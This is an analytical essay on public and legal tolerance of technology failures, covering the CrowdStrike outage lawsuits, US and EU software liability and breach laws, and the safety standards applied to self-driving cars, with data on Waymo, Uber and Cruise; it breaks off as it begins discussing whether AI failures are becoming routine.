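Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at around $500 million. Its contract with CrowdStrike limited what it could recover by capping CrowdStrike's liability and excluding consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as those from cancelled flights. CrowdStrike also argued that, under the economic loss rule, Delta could not turn a contract dispute into a negligence claim, according to NBC Philadelphia.

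Delta tried to get around both obstacles by alleging gross negligence. Georgia law defines this as a failure to take even slight care, and a contract there generally cannot excuse it. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta claimed that CrowdStrike had released the update with almost no testing and without rolling it out in stages. Delta also alleged computer trespass, claiming that the update had reached its machines without its consent.

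In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let both claims proceed. She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. News reports disagreed about who had won. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed the claims Ellerbe dismissed and suggested the contract would still cap any damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the company to pay at most "single-digit millions of dollars"; an award of $5 million would cover one per cent of Delta's estimated loss.

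CrowdStrike blames Delta for much of that loss. In its own suit, described by ASIS International, CrowdStrike said that other major airlines were operating almost normally by the next day, while Delta struggled for several days. If this is right, Delta's own systems prolonged the disruption, and it would be unfair to hold CrowdStrike liable for the whole loss. iTnews reports in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* that the federal government investigated Delta's handling of the disruption and later closed the case.

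Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so a disclaimer could not block their claims. They sued for the cost of new flights, taxis, hotel rooms, medication and missed work. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) dismissed their suit in June 2025 under the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that blocks state-law claims relating to airline services. Congress included that provision to spare airlines a patchwork of state rules, as CrowdStrike (2025) noted when it announced the decision, but in this case it protected a software company. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 20 May 2026 in a one-word ruling, *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). Two weeks later the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that CrowdStrike should be liable for the stress and physical injuries they suffered while stranded, according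 to Chiem (2026), in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*. Passengers who sued Delta had more success. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge let them pursue some claims that the court had earlier dismissed.

Investors, like travellers, failed in their suit against CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed it in January 2026, and they did not appeal, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Delta's case was still in discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. By then the company had recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage, after insurance, much of it for lawyers and other professional services. Its settlement offers to customers were too small to affect its accounts,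 and insurance covered them entirely. For comparison, the insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

Some customers may have recovered more than these figures suggest. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer refuses to pay for the airline's losses. The insurer, which has a financial interest in the claim, says third parties have already compensated United in full.

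Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike after the outage, and its new advance billings were 18 per cent higher in the quarter to April 2026 than a year earlier. This may reflect satisfaction with the product, the discounts and extra services the company offered afterwards, or the difficulty of replacing security software on thousands of machines. It doesn't show that customers thought the outage was acceptable. The first passengers sued within 17 days, but a class action needs only a few plaintiffs and a law firm, so the lawsuit isn't evidence of widespread anger either.

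### Laws that require a company to admit its failures

The main American response to data breaches has been to make companies disclose them. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains that California's law, which took effect in 2003, was the first in the world, and that every other state has since passed one. A basic notification law doesn't set a standard for how well a company must protect people's data, so a company that protected it badly can still comply by sending out its letters on time.

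Disclosure still gives companies some reason to prevent breaches. Notification letters are expensive and embarrassing, and California did not require them for encrypted data, so a company could avoid sending them by encrypting its files. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state notification laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about six per cent. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also think notification can nudge organisations towards better security, but they warn against expecting people who receive a letter to protect themselves or take their business elsewhere. Their warning is consistent with the research on passwords and breach fatigue.

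The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to provide "appropriate security" for personal data as well as to disclose breaches. An organisation must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Many American laws allow 30 to 60 days, and companies on average used all the time allowed.

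California has since gone further too, with a law that took effect in 2020. If a company's failure to take reasonable care exposes certain kinds of data, affected residents can claim between $100 and $750 each (now adjusted for inflation) without proving any loss. A breach affecting a million Californians could cost the company at least $100 million. But both the Californian and the European rules apply to the organisation that held the data. If hackers got in through a faulty program, the program's maker does not have to notify anyone or pay under these rules.

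### Easterly and Schneier on what the public accepts

Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued in a February 2023 speech at Carnegie Mellon University that this arrangement survives because people have "normalized" it. The speech's title, *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, adapts that of Nader's book. Easterly said that Americans had come to accept products with hundreds or thousands of defects, and to leave security to the consumers and small organisations least able to handle it. In most companies, she added, security was the job of technical staff who had little power over what the company bought. She cited Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster as the general pattern.

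Easterly compared blaming a company for failing to install a patch to blaming bad drivers for car crashes, as people did in the first half of the twentieth century. She said people seldom ask why the product needed so many patches. She wanted software manufacturers to build in security from the start and switch on protective features by default. She also wanted Congress to stop manufacturers from disclaiming liability by contract, set higher standards of care for software in critical infrastructure, and protect companies that followed good practice from lawsuits.

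Her evidence about manufacturers is better than her evidence about the public. She treated the acceptance of Patch Tuesday as a sign that people tolerate danger. But Microsoft introduced the monthly schedule in 2003 to replace patches that arrived unpredictably, and system administrators may welcome the predictability without approving of the flaws. Most other people have probably never heard of it. Vaughan's concept also fits software poorly, because the industry as a whole never had a safety standard to drift from.

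Some figures in the speech suggest that users' behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Apple reported that 95 per cent of people with an iCloud account used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. At Twitter the figure was under 3 per cent. Apple had made multi-factor authentication the default. The two services differ in other ways, but it seems unlikely that so large a gap reflects how much their users care about security. Many of Apple's customers were presumably content to use whatever the company had set up.

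Bruce Schneier, in *What Will It Take?*, an essay from 2021, offers a different explanation for the lack of public pressure. He had spent decades waiting for an incident big enough to change policy. Hackers had broken into the government's personnel office and taken the records of 147 million Americans from Equifax, and ransomware had shut down hospitals. Yet even spectacular failures, he wrote, leave 99.9 per cent of the country unaffected, and cybersecurity has never been a campaign issue. (The Equifax breach exposed nearly half the population, so he must mean harm that people notice.)

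Many of Schneier's colleagues expected that only a deadly attack would change this. He thought fear would not be enough, because voters and legislators would also need to believe that a safer alternative was possible. Otherwise they would see breaches as inevitable. He wanted engineers to build working examples of secure systems so there would be an answer when people asked what could be done.

Schneier's condition resembles Kingdon's requirement for a workable proposal, and the history of the 1966 Act supports it. But he sets too high a standard when he says that engineers don't yet have the technology for a truly secure internet. Congress passed the Act before anyone could build a car that prevented all deaths. Easterly's speech described partial remedies that companies could use immediately. She said that about two-thirds of known vulnerabilities were memory errors, which programmers can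 largely prevent by using languages such as Rust instead of C or C++. That share is close to what Microsoft and Google have found in their own large C and C++ programs, but it is probably too high for software in general. Still, at the time of the speech, Google had found no memory vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code.

### How far does the comparison with cars hold?

Cars don't usually face attackers, so a crash test that is realistic today will still be realistic in ten years. Attackers keep looking for ways into software, and a product that passed every known test may fail when someone invents a new method. It is therefore unreasonable to hold a software company responsible for every successful attack. But many attacks exploit weaknesses that engineers have understood for decades, and a company that gives every webcam the same password can predict that someone will break in. Courts could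 treat a foreseeable attack as they treated foreseeable overloading in the recall cases.

Software also changes constantly. A regulator can learn a good deal about a new car model by crashing a few examples, but a program may change every week. Testing each version would be slow, and might even be dangerous if an urgent repair had to wait for approval. A rule for software therefore has to deal mainly with how a company designs, tests and updates its products. An automatic update can carry a repair to most computers within days, whereas about a quarter of recalled cars never get repaired. But the same channel can deliver a fault to everyone within an hour, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

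Much software is free. The hackers who stole data from Equifax got in through Apache Struts, a free program that volunteers maintain and thousands of companies use. If those volunteers had been liable for the losses, they would have had a strong reason to stop maintaining it. This is a good argument for exempting people who give software away, but a weak one for exempting companies that use free components in products they sell. Carmakers are responsible for the parts they buy from suppliers, and software companies could likewise be responsible for the free components they use.

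Carmakers once used disclaimers to limit their liability, as software companies do now. In 1955 the steering on Helen Henningsen's new Plymouth failed ten days after delivery, and the car hit a wall. The manufacturer's standard warranty promised only to replace defective parts. In 1960 the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to enforce that limit, so courts had begun to hold carmakers responsible for defects six years before Congress passed its car safety law. Software users have won no equivalent ruling, probably because most of them have lost only money or data, whereas Henningsen was physically injured.

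### The industry's case against liability

Trade associations have mostly argued against particular rules, but their complaints and CrowdStrike's defence in court together form a general case against liability. Nobody can write a large program without errors, as Easterly accepts. Customers also share control over the result, because they decide how to configure a program, when to patch it and whether to keep backups. Delta's slow recovery shows how much those decisions can matter.

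Large businesses can negotiate their contracts and buy insurance. If a supplier had to cover all its customers' losses, it would have to charge every customer for the risk, including those who would rather bear it themselves and pay less. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) reports similar reasoning in the passengers' case, that suppliers liable for disrupted flights would charge airlines more.

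The size of the possible losses is a more serious difficulty. A single error can hit every customer at once, which makes the losses hard to insure. CrowdStrike's revenue in the financial year before the outage was about $3.1 billion, so paying the $5.4 billion in losses that Parametrix estimated would have taken more than 20 months' revenue and might have destroyed the company. Its customers would then have lost their protection against attacks as well. Fear of such a bill could also make companies slower to release urgent updates or less willing to admit flaws.

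These are good reasons to limit liability and, as Easterly proposed, to protect companies that take proper care, but they don't justify letting a company exclude nearly all liability. In the CrowdStrike case, for example, no attacker was involved, and if Delta is right, the company could have found the error by trying the file on one computer. Customers could not have known that it hadn't run that test. A rule that made the company pay even a tenth of the estimated losses, or $540 million, would have left it in business and given it a strong financial reason to test the file first.

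The argument from contracts is also much stronger for Delta than for a household or a dentist's office, which can't negotiate with a software company. The stranded passengers had no contract with one.

### The American rule that lasted less than four years

The Biden administration endorsed software liability in its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, but Congress passed no such law before Biden left office. The administration relied instead on the government's power as a customer. From 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to buy software only from companies that attested to following secure development practices, and CISA later wrote a common form for these attestations. Companies reported on their own conduct, and for most products nobody checked. But a false statement to the government can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit, so the form created a small amount of liability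 where there had been almost none.

On 23 January 2026 the Trump administration's budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it "unproven and burdensome". Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that agencies may still use the form, and that they must keep inventories of their software and decide for themselves what assurances to demand. They may also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

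Industry groups welcomed the change. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance told Cybersecurity Dive that the form had been hard to apply consistently and had diverted resources from real risks. Some complaints were reasonable, since agencies added their own questions and some asked companies to vouch for products too old for anyone to call secure. Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on the policy under Biden, replied that the form took about three hours to complete. James Lewis, a former official, argued that "the real burden" was companies' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security, and that the paperwork was never the main objection.

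If Lewis is right, the form was starting to work as intended. But the rule was new and agencies applied it unevenly, so nobody can show that it made software safer. Ending it may also make compliance harder for some of the companies that opposed it, if each agency now writes its own form. In a later Foreign Affairs essay, Easterly says American policy has produced a market with no enforceable baseline for security, in which unsafe design is a rational business choice.

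### Two European laws

The European Union has adopted both a safety standard and a liability rule. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in Europe that connects to a device or network, wherever the seller is based. The new Product Liability Directive updates a 1985 law that lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving fault.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
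|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Sets security requirements that products must meet before sale | Makes software a product, with strict liability for defects |
| Timing | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Who enforces it | National authorities | Injured people, in national courts |
| Consequence for the maker | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data |
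| Free software | Exempt if not part of a commercial activity, with light duties for some supporting organisations | Exempt if not part of a commercial activity |

Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and give more details within 72 hours. This duty falls on the software's maker, whereas breach-notification laws apply to the organisation that lost the data. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make them secure by default and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Most will assess their own products, so the effect of these rules will depend largely on how closely the authorities check.

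The liability directive deals with several obstacles that American claimants face. A company cannot use a licence to exclude its liability under the directive. It may be liable for harm caused by failing to supply a security update, and it owes the victim no less if a hacker exploited the defect. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove.

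However, the directive would have done little for most victims of the CrowdStrike outage. Only individuals can claim under it, so airlines could not, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a traveller's hotel bill. A patient injured because a hospital's computers had crashed might have a claim. The Cyber Resilience Act could have exposed the company to a fine if its testing was inadequate, but the fine would not have compensated the victims.

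The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without further legislation. The liability rules are a directive, which each state has to write into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its product liability act. If a state misses the deadline, its judges have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. France was due to adopt the original directive by 1988 but did not do so until 1998.

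### Why did Europe and the United States take different paths?

Public demand does not seem to explain the difference, since there is little sign that Europeans were pressing for safer software or that Americans were content. The European Commission announced the Cyber Resilience Act in 2021 without a mass campaign behind it, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 517 votes to 12. Few European voters could have said what was in it. In the United States, a 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 72 per cent of adults wanted more regulation of what companies do with people's data, and only 7 per cent wanted less. About six in ten doubted that anything they did would make much difference to their privacy. The survey was about data, not defective software, but its results look more like resignation than approval.

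The European laws are also evidence against Schneier's view that political incentives depend on voters' demands. Officials took the lead, as they did with American car safety before the General Motors scandal. Voters' indifference may even have helped, because nobody had to ask them to give up anything they valued, and secure default settings are much less annoying than a car that won't start.

Institutions explain more of the difference. The EU had for decades required makers of toys, machinery and many other products to meet common safety rules, and it already had a strict liability law that it could amend. Its officials could therefore present software as one more product that needed the same rules in every country. The Biden administration could not get a liability law through Congress, so it issued a memorandum, which the next administration cancelled with a memorandum of its own. To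 undo the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the European Parliament and a majority of national governments would have to agree.

Industry structure probably matters too, because most of the largest software companies are American. European legislators could expect foreign firms to bear much of the cost, while members of Congress would be regulating some of their country's most valuable companies. But the laws also apply to European makers of machinery and household appliances, and open-source developers in Europe objected strongly enough to win an exemption. Nobody has measured how much each influence contributed, and two cases, Europe and the United States, are too few to separate them.

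American users may get some of the benefit anyway, because a company that has to remove default passwords and provide five years of updates for Europe will often find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. The European right to compensation does not come with the product, so an American injured by it would still have to start with the terms of the licence.

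## Are self-driving cars held to a stricter standard than human drivers?

Self-driving cars introduce a new cause of death on roads where people already accept deaths caused by human drivers. A broken leg is the same whether a computer or a tired driver caused it, so if people react differently, they must be responding to something besides the injury. The surveys of dread and unknown risk found that new hazards outside people's control tend to seem worse than old ones. Distrust of the companies and the way the law treats products could also contribute.

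### How much safer do people want them to be?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths. Each person saw a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said which they would accept. Some answered about ordinary traffic and the rest about a future in which cars drove themselves. The researchers based their estimate on the rates that equal shares of each group accepted.

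In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table compares the death rates that half the participants would accept with the actual rates at the time.

| Deaths a year per 100,000 people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Acceptable from human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
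| Actual | 8.5 | 18.8 |

By this measure, Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be about 4.5 times as safe as human drivers, and the Chinese about 4.2 times. But the actual death rate was 8.5 times what half of the Koreans would accept from human drivers, and about 90 times what half of the Chinese would. This is further evidence that people don't approve of the risks they live with on the roads. The answers are hard to take literally, though, because Chinese participants lived with twice the Korean death rate but said they would accept only a fifth of what the Koreans would. The researchers acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers.

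As a check, Liu and colleagues asked 120 young Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. The participants rated its risk about as acceptable (4.61 out of 10) as another group had rated the risk of an average human taxi driver (4.62). However, the researchers did not test any safety level between equally safe and five times as safe, so a taxi only twice as safe might have been rated just as acceptable.

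Americans also hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,745 people, half of them about self-driving cars and half about human drivers working for Uber or Lyft. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer crashes than an average driver. In a later experiment with 1,925 online workers, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent.

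People get into taxis every day without knowing the driver's record, so 68 per cent can't be their real minimum, and 79 per cent probably isn't either. The 11-point gap is better evidence of a double standard than either number alone.

### Why people ask for more

Shariff and his co-authors suspected that people compare self-driving cars with themselves and overrate their own driving. Bonnefon explains in The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that if only 2 per cent of drivers think they are below average, only 2 per cent will want a car slightly better than average. In the survey of 1,745 people, the median participant thought that 66 per cent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated themselves more highly demanded more from self-driving cars.

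The experiment with online workers casts doubt on overconfidence as the explanation. Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants placed themselves around the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less from human drivers than the others did, but their demands on self-driving cars did not differ significantly. Overconfidence may therefore accompany the strict standard without causing much of it.

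Lower trust is a better-supported explanation. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi as safe as the average human driver. Students who imagined a self-driving taxi felt more fear, trusted it less and found its risk less acceptable than those who imagined a human-driven one. Lower trust statistically accounted for the lower acceptance, while fear only helped explain why the Korean students were less willing to ride. Someone can therefore be afraid to ride in a robotaxi and still find its risk acceptable. Some students may have doubted that the self-driving taxi was as safe as the researchers said. If so, they were applying the same standard as everyone else to a taxi they thought might be less safe.

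Advertising self-driving cars as lifesavers may also make people react more harshly when one hits somebody. Shariff and colleagues cite research on "betrayal aversion", the tendency to react especially badly to harm from something that was supposed to protect you. Participants chose a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working over one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself.

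One might expect people who are fed up with human drivers to welcome the alternative. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, tested this with a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 Americans. In that survey, 49 per cent said people in their area drove less safely than five years earlier. Those who saw speeding, phone use and drunk driving as bigger local problems were very slightly more likely to think that AI would drive better than a person, once the analysis allowed for their general view of AI. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which offset most of the effect:

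Direct effect: +0.031 standard deviations

Effect through lower enthusiasm for AI: −0.073 × 0.293 ≈ −0.021

Net effect: about +0.01

Dissatisfaction with human drivers apparently does little to make people want automated ones. General enthusiasm for AI mattered roughly nine times as much as the direct effect. Using the same survey, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, also found that views of AI driving depended more on trust than on worry about AI. The survey took place only once, so it can't show how opinion changes in a town where driving gets worse.

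### Two crashes that ended two companies' programmes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and relied on a human operator to intervene, but the operator was watching a television programme on her phone.

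Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. They therefore blamed the driver, as is common after a crash, even though the car was driving itself. About 37,000 people died on American roads in the year of the crash, and Shariff and colleagues note that none of the other deaths attracted nearly as much attention.

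In the second case, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped. It then misclassified the collision, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California let Cruise continue for 22 days. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then suspended its driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm Cruise hired later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The incomplete reports also led to federal penalties of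 $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The delay suggests that the collision alone would not have cost Cruise its permits. But regulators learned of the dragging and the incomplete disclosure at about the same time, so nobody can fully separate their reactions to the two. A later case provides a little more evidence. In January 2026 a car operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo kept operating after NHTSA opened an investigation. However, the child's injuries were minor, while those of the woman in San Francisco were severe.

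Arizona suspended Uber but let Waymo continue, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. California suspended Cruise and likewise let Waymo continue. If officials had mainly feared the technology because it was unfamiliar, they would have had little reason to treat the companies so differently.

### How safe are the driverless cars now?

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities.

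| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human rates come from police reports and local mileage, and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, and the airbag figures, which do not use it, also show an 82 per cent reduction.

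The figures for serious injuries imply that Waymo's cars were in three such crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but a fleet that averaged more than about nine would rarely have so few, so the true reduction by Waymo's method is probably at least 85 per cent. Missing records could change this estimate more than chance could, because Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it obtains the police report.

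Deaths are harder to judge. The national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths over this distance, but a fleet no safer than average would still have about a one in twenty chance of recording none. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for city streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately.

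*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an analysis by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Self-driving car companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Waymo did slightly worse than humans in Austin, where it had driven little.

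Comparing self-driving cars with all human drivers sets an easy standard in one respect, because that group includes drunk people and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for its cars than for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. No comparable crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

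An 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes makes Waymo's cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, which is more than participants in China and South Korea asked for. Its competitors can't be judged the same way because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### Few tests beforehand, strict treatment afterwards

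In the United States, a new driver has to pass a driving test, but federal law doesn't require one for the software that drives a car. Federal design standards cover the vehicle's equipment, such as its brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. Some states have additional requirements. California, for example, requires permits from the DMV and, for a passenger service, from the Public Utilities Commission.

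The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would set federal standards, override state laws on self-driving cars and allow cars without steering wheels (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee passed it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that every Democrat opposed it because they thought it too early to take authority away from the states. Debbie Dingell, who had co-sponsored the bill, was among those opposed (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

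By June the full committee had approved a vehicle safety bill with no major provisions on self-driving cars (Holland & Knight, 2026). In May another committee voted 62 to 2 for a broad transport bill that includes rules for self-driving trucks and other commercial vehicles. Those rules would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough, but Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that they would not cover most robotaxis. Covington (2026) describes regulators as easing existing rules to speed up deployment.

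When something goes wrong, self-driving cars face much harsher legal consequences than human drivers. In late 2025, schools in Austin recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, once while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Surveys of bus drivers suggest that human motorists illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, and those caught usually receive a fine.

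Part of this difference comes from the law. The police deal with a person who drives badly, but self-driving software is part of the product, so its mistakes can count as defects and lead to a recall. Americans accepted recalls of faulty cars long before robotaxis existed, while continuing to blame most crashes on drivers. When a car drives itself, people expect the manufacturer to fix errors that they excuse in one another.

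### Do strict standards cost lives?

The main argument for leniency comes from a 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In it, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They concluded that the lenient policy could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years, because the cars would start preventing deaths sooner and would improve with experience on the road.

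Most of that benefit depends on the cars improving. Suppose that cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers took over a tenth of American driving, and that much better cars later took over half of it.

Early stage: 36,640 deaths × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 366 lives saved a year

Later stage, with cars 80 per cent safer: 36,640 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 14,656 lives saved a year

Reaching the later stage one year sooner would save as many lives as 40 years of the early stage. But if an early crash caused a backlash that delayed the later stage by a year, the loss would be just as large. Liu and colleagues fear such a backlash, but they also warn that a strict standard would keep the cars from getting the experience they need. So far, the backlash has mostly hit the companies responsible. Uber and Cruise gave up, and Waymo grew. This is a reason to stop a careless company quickly rather than make every company wait.

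Fleet-wide faults are a better reason for strictness than the average crash rate. Thousands of Waymo cars can make the same mistake around a school bus, while a person's bad habit affects only that person's driving. Waymo's record also combines years of different software versions, so a good average can't guarantee that the next update is safe. According to reports in October 2026, the company planned to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, which would increase the harm a bad update could do. IIHS considers current federal data inadequate for monitoring a large-scale expansion.

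Critics also have reason to distrust the industry's promises. Its supporters have often said that automation could prevent about 94 per cent of deaths because human error causes that share of crashes. As Shariff and colleagues point out, investigators often infer human error only because they find no mechanical fault, and the claim assumes that computers will make no new kinds of mistake. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) says the main ethical issue is who decides that a car is safe enough, and on what data. Waymo has answered the question about data better than anyone else, but it also decides for itself when its software is ready.

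One objection to self-driving cars is that people on the street never consented to them. San Francisco officials opposed the expansion of robotaxis in August 2023, but the state commission approved it. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with drunk drivers either. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and if that figure is right, a pedestrian who cares only about safety should prefer Waymos to human drivers. Consent still matters when a company tests an unproven car, as Uber did in Tempe, because the people nearby bear a risk that nobody has measured.

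People who argue that delaying self-driving cars will lead to more deaths also tend to assume that human driving won't get safer. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, urged Congress to require safety technology that is already available, such as systems that detect impaired drivers. Waymo replies to this kind of argument that society can both make ordinary cars safer and adopt self-driving ones. That is true, but every improvement in ordinary cars reduces the number of lives that would be lost by waiting for automation.

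### Is acceptance growing?

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By spring 2026, its cars were covering about 50 million miles every three months, as many as in the whole period IIHS studied. But Waymo also opened in more places, and a few enthusiasts can take many rides. In one of Shariff and colleagues' surveys, 19 of 449 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it were among the worst drivers in the country.

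Attitudes have changed less. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found that the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, just after Herzberg's death. It was 68 per cent in early 2023 and 61 per cent in early 2025, when only 13 per cent said they would trust one. Concern may fall as a technology becomes common, but research on societal risk would predict the most concern at the current stage, with robotaxis still rare in most of the country and spreading fast in a few cities. The AAA's surveys can't test this, because most respondents had no robotaxis where they lived. Surveying the same residents about both fear and regulation, before and after a service opened, would show whether people who get used to the cars also want fewer rules for them.

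## Are AI failures becoming routine, and does that weaken the demand for rules?

Some AI failures are already routine. Chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes, and since 2023 lawyers have filed hundreds of court documents citing cases that an AI model invented. Judges usually punish the lawyer for not checking, much as people blame the driver after a crash. It is less clear whether people are also getting used to more serious failures. Developers may be growing used to warning signs inside their companies, and the public may be growing used to what it reads in the news, though either could happen without the other.

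### The case that developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating the process Vaughan described at NASA, through four mechanisms that also preceded other disasters.

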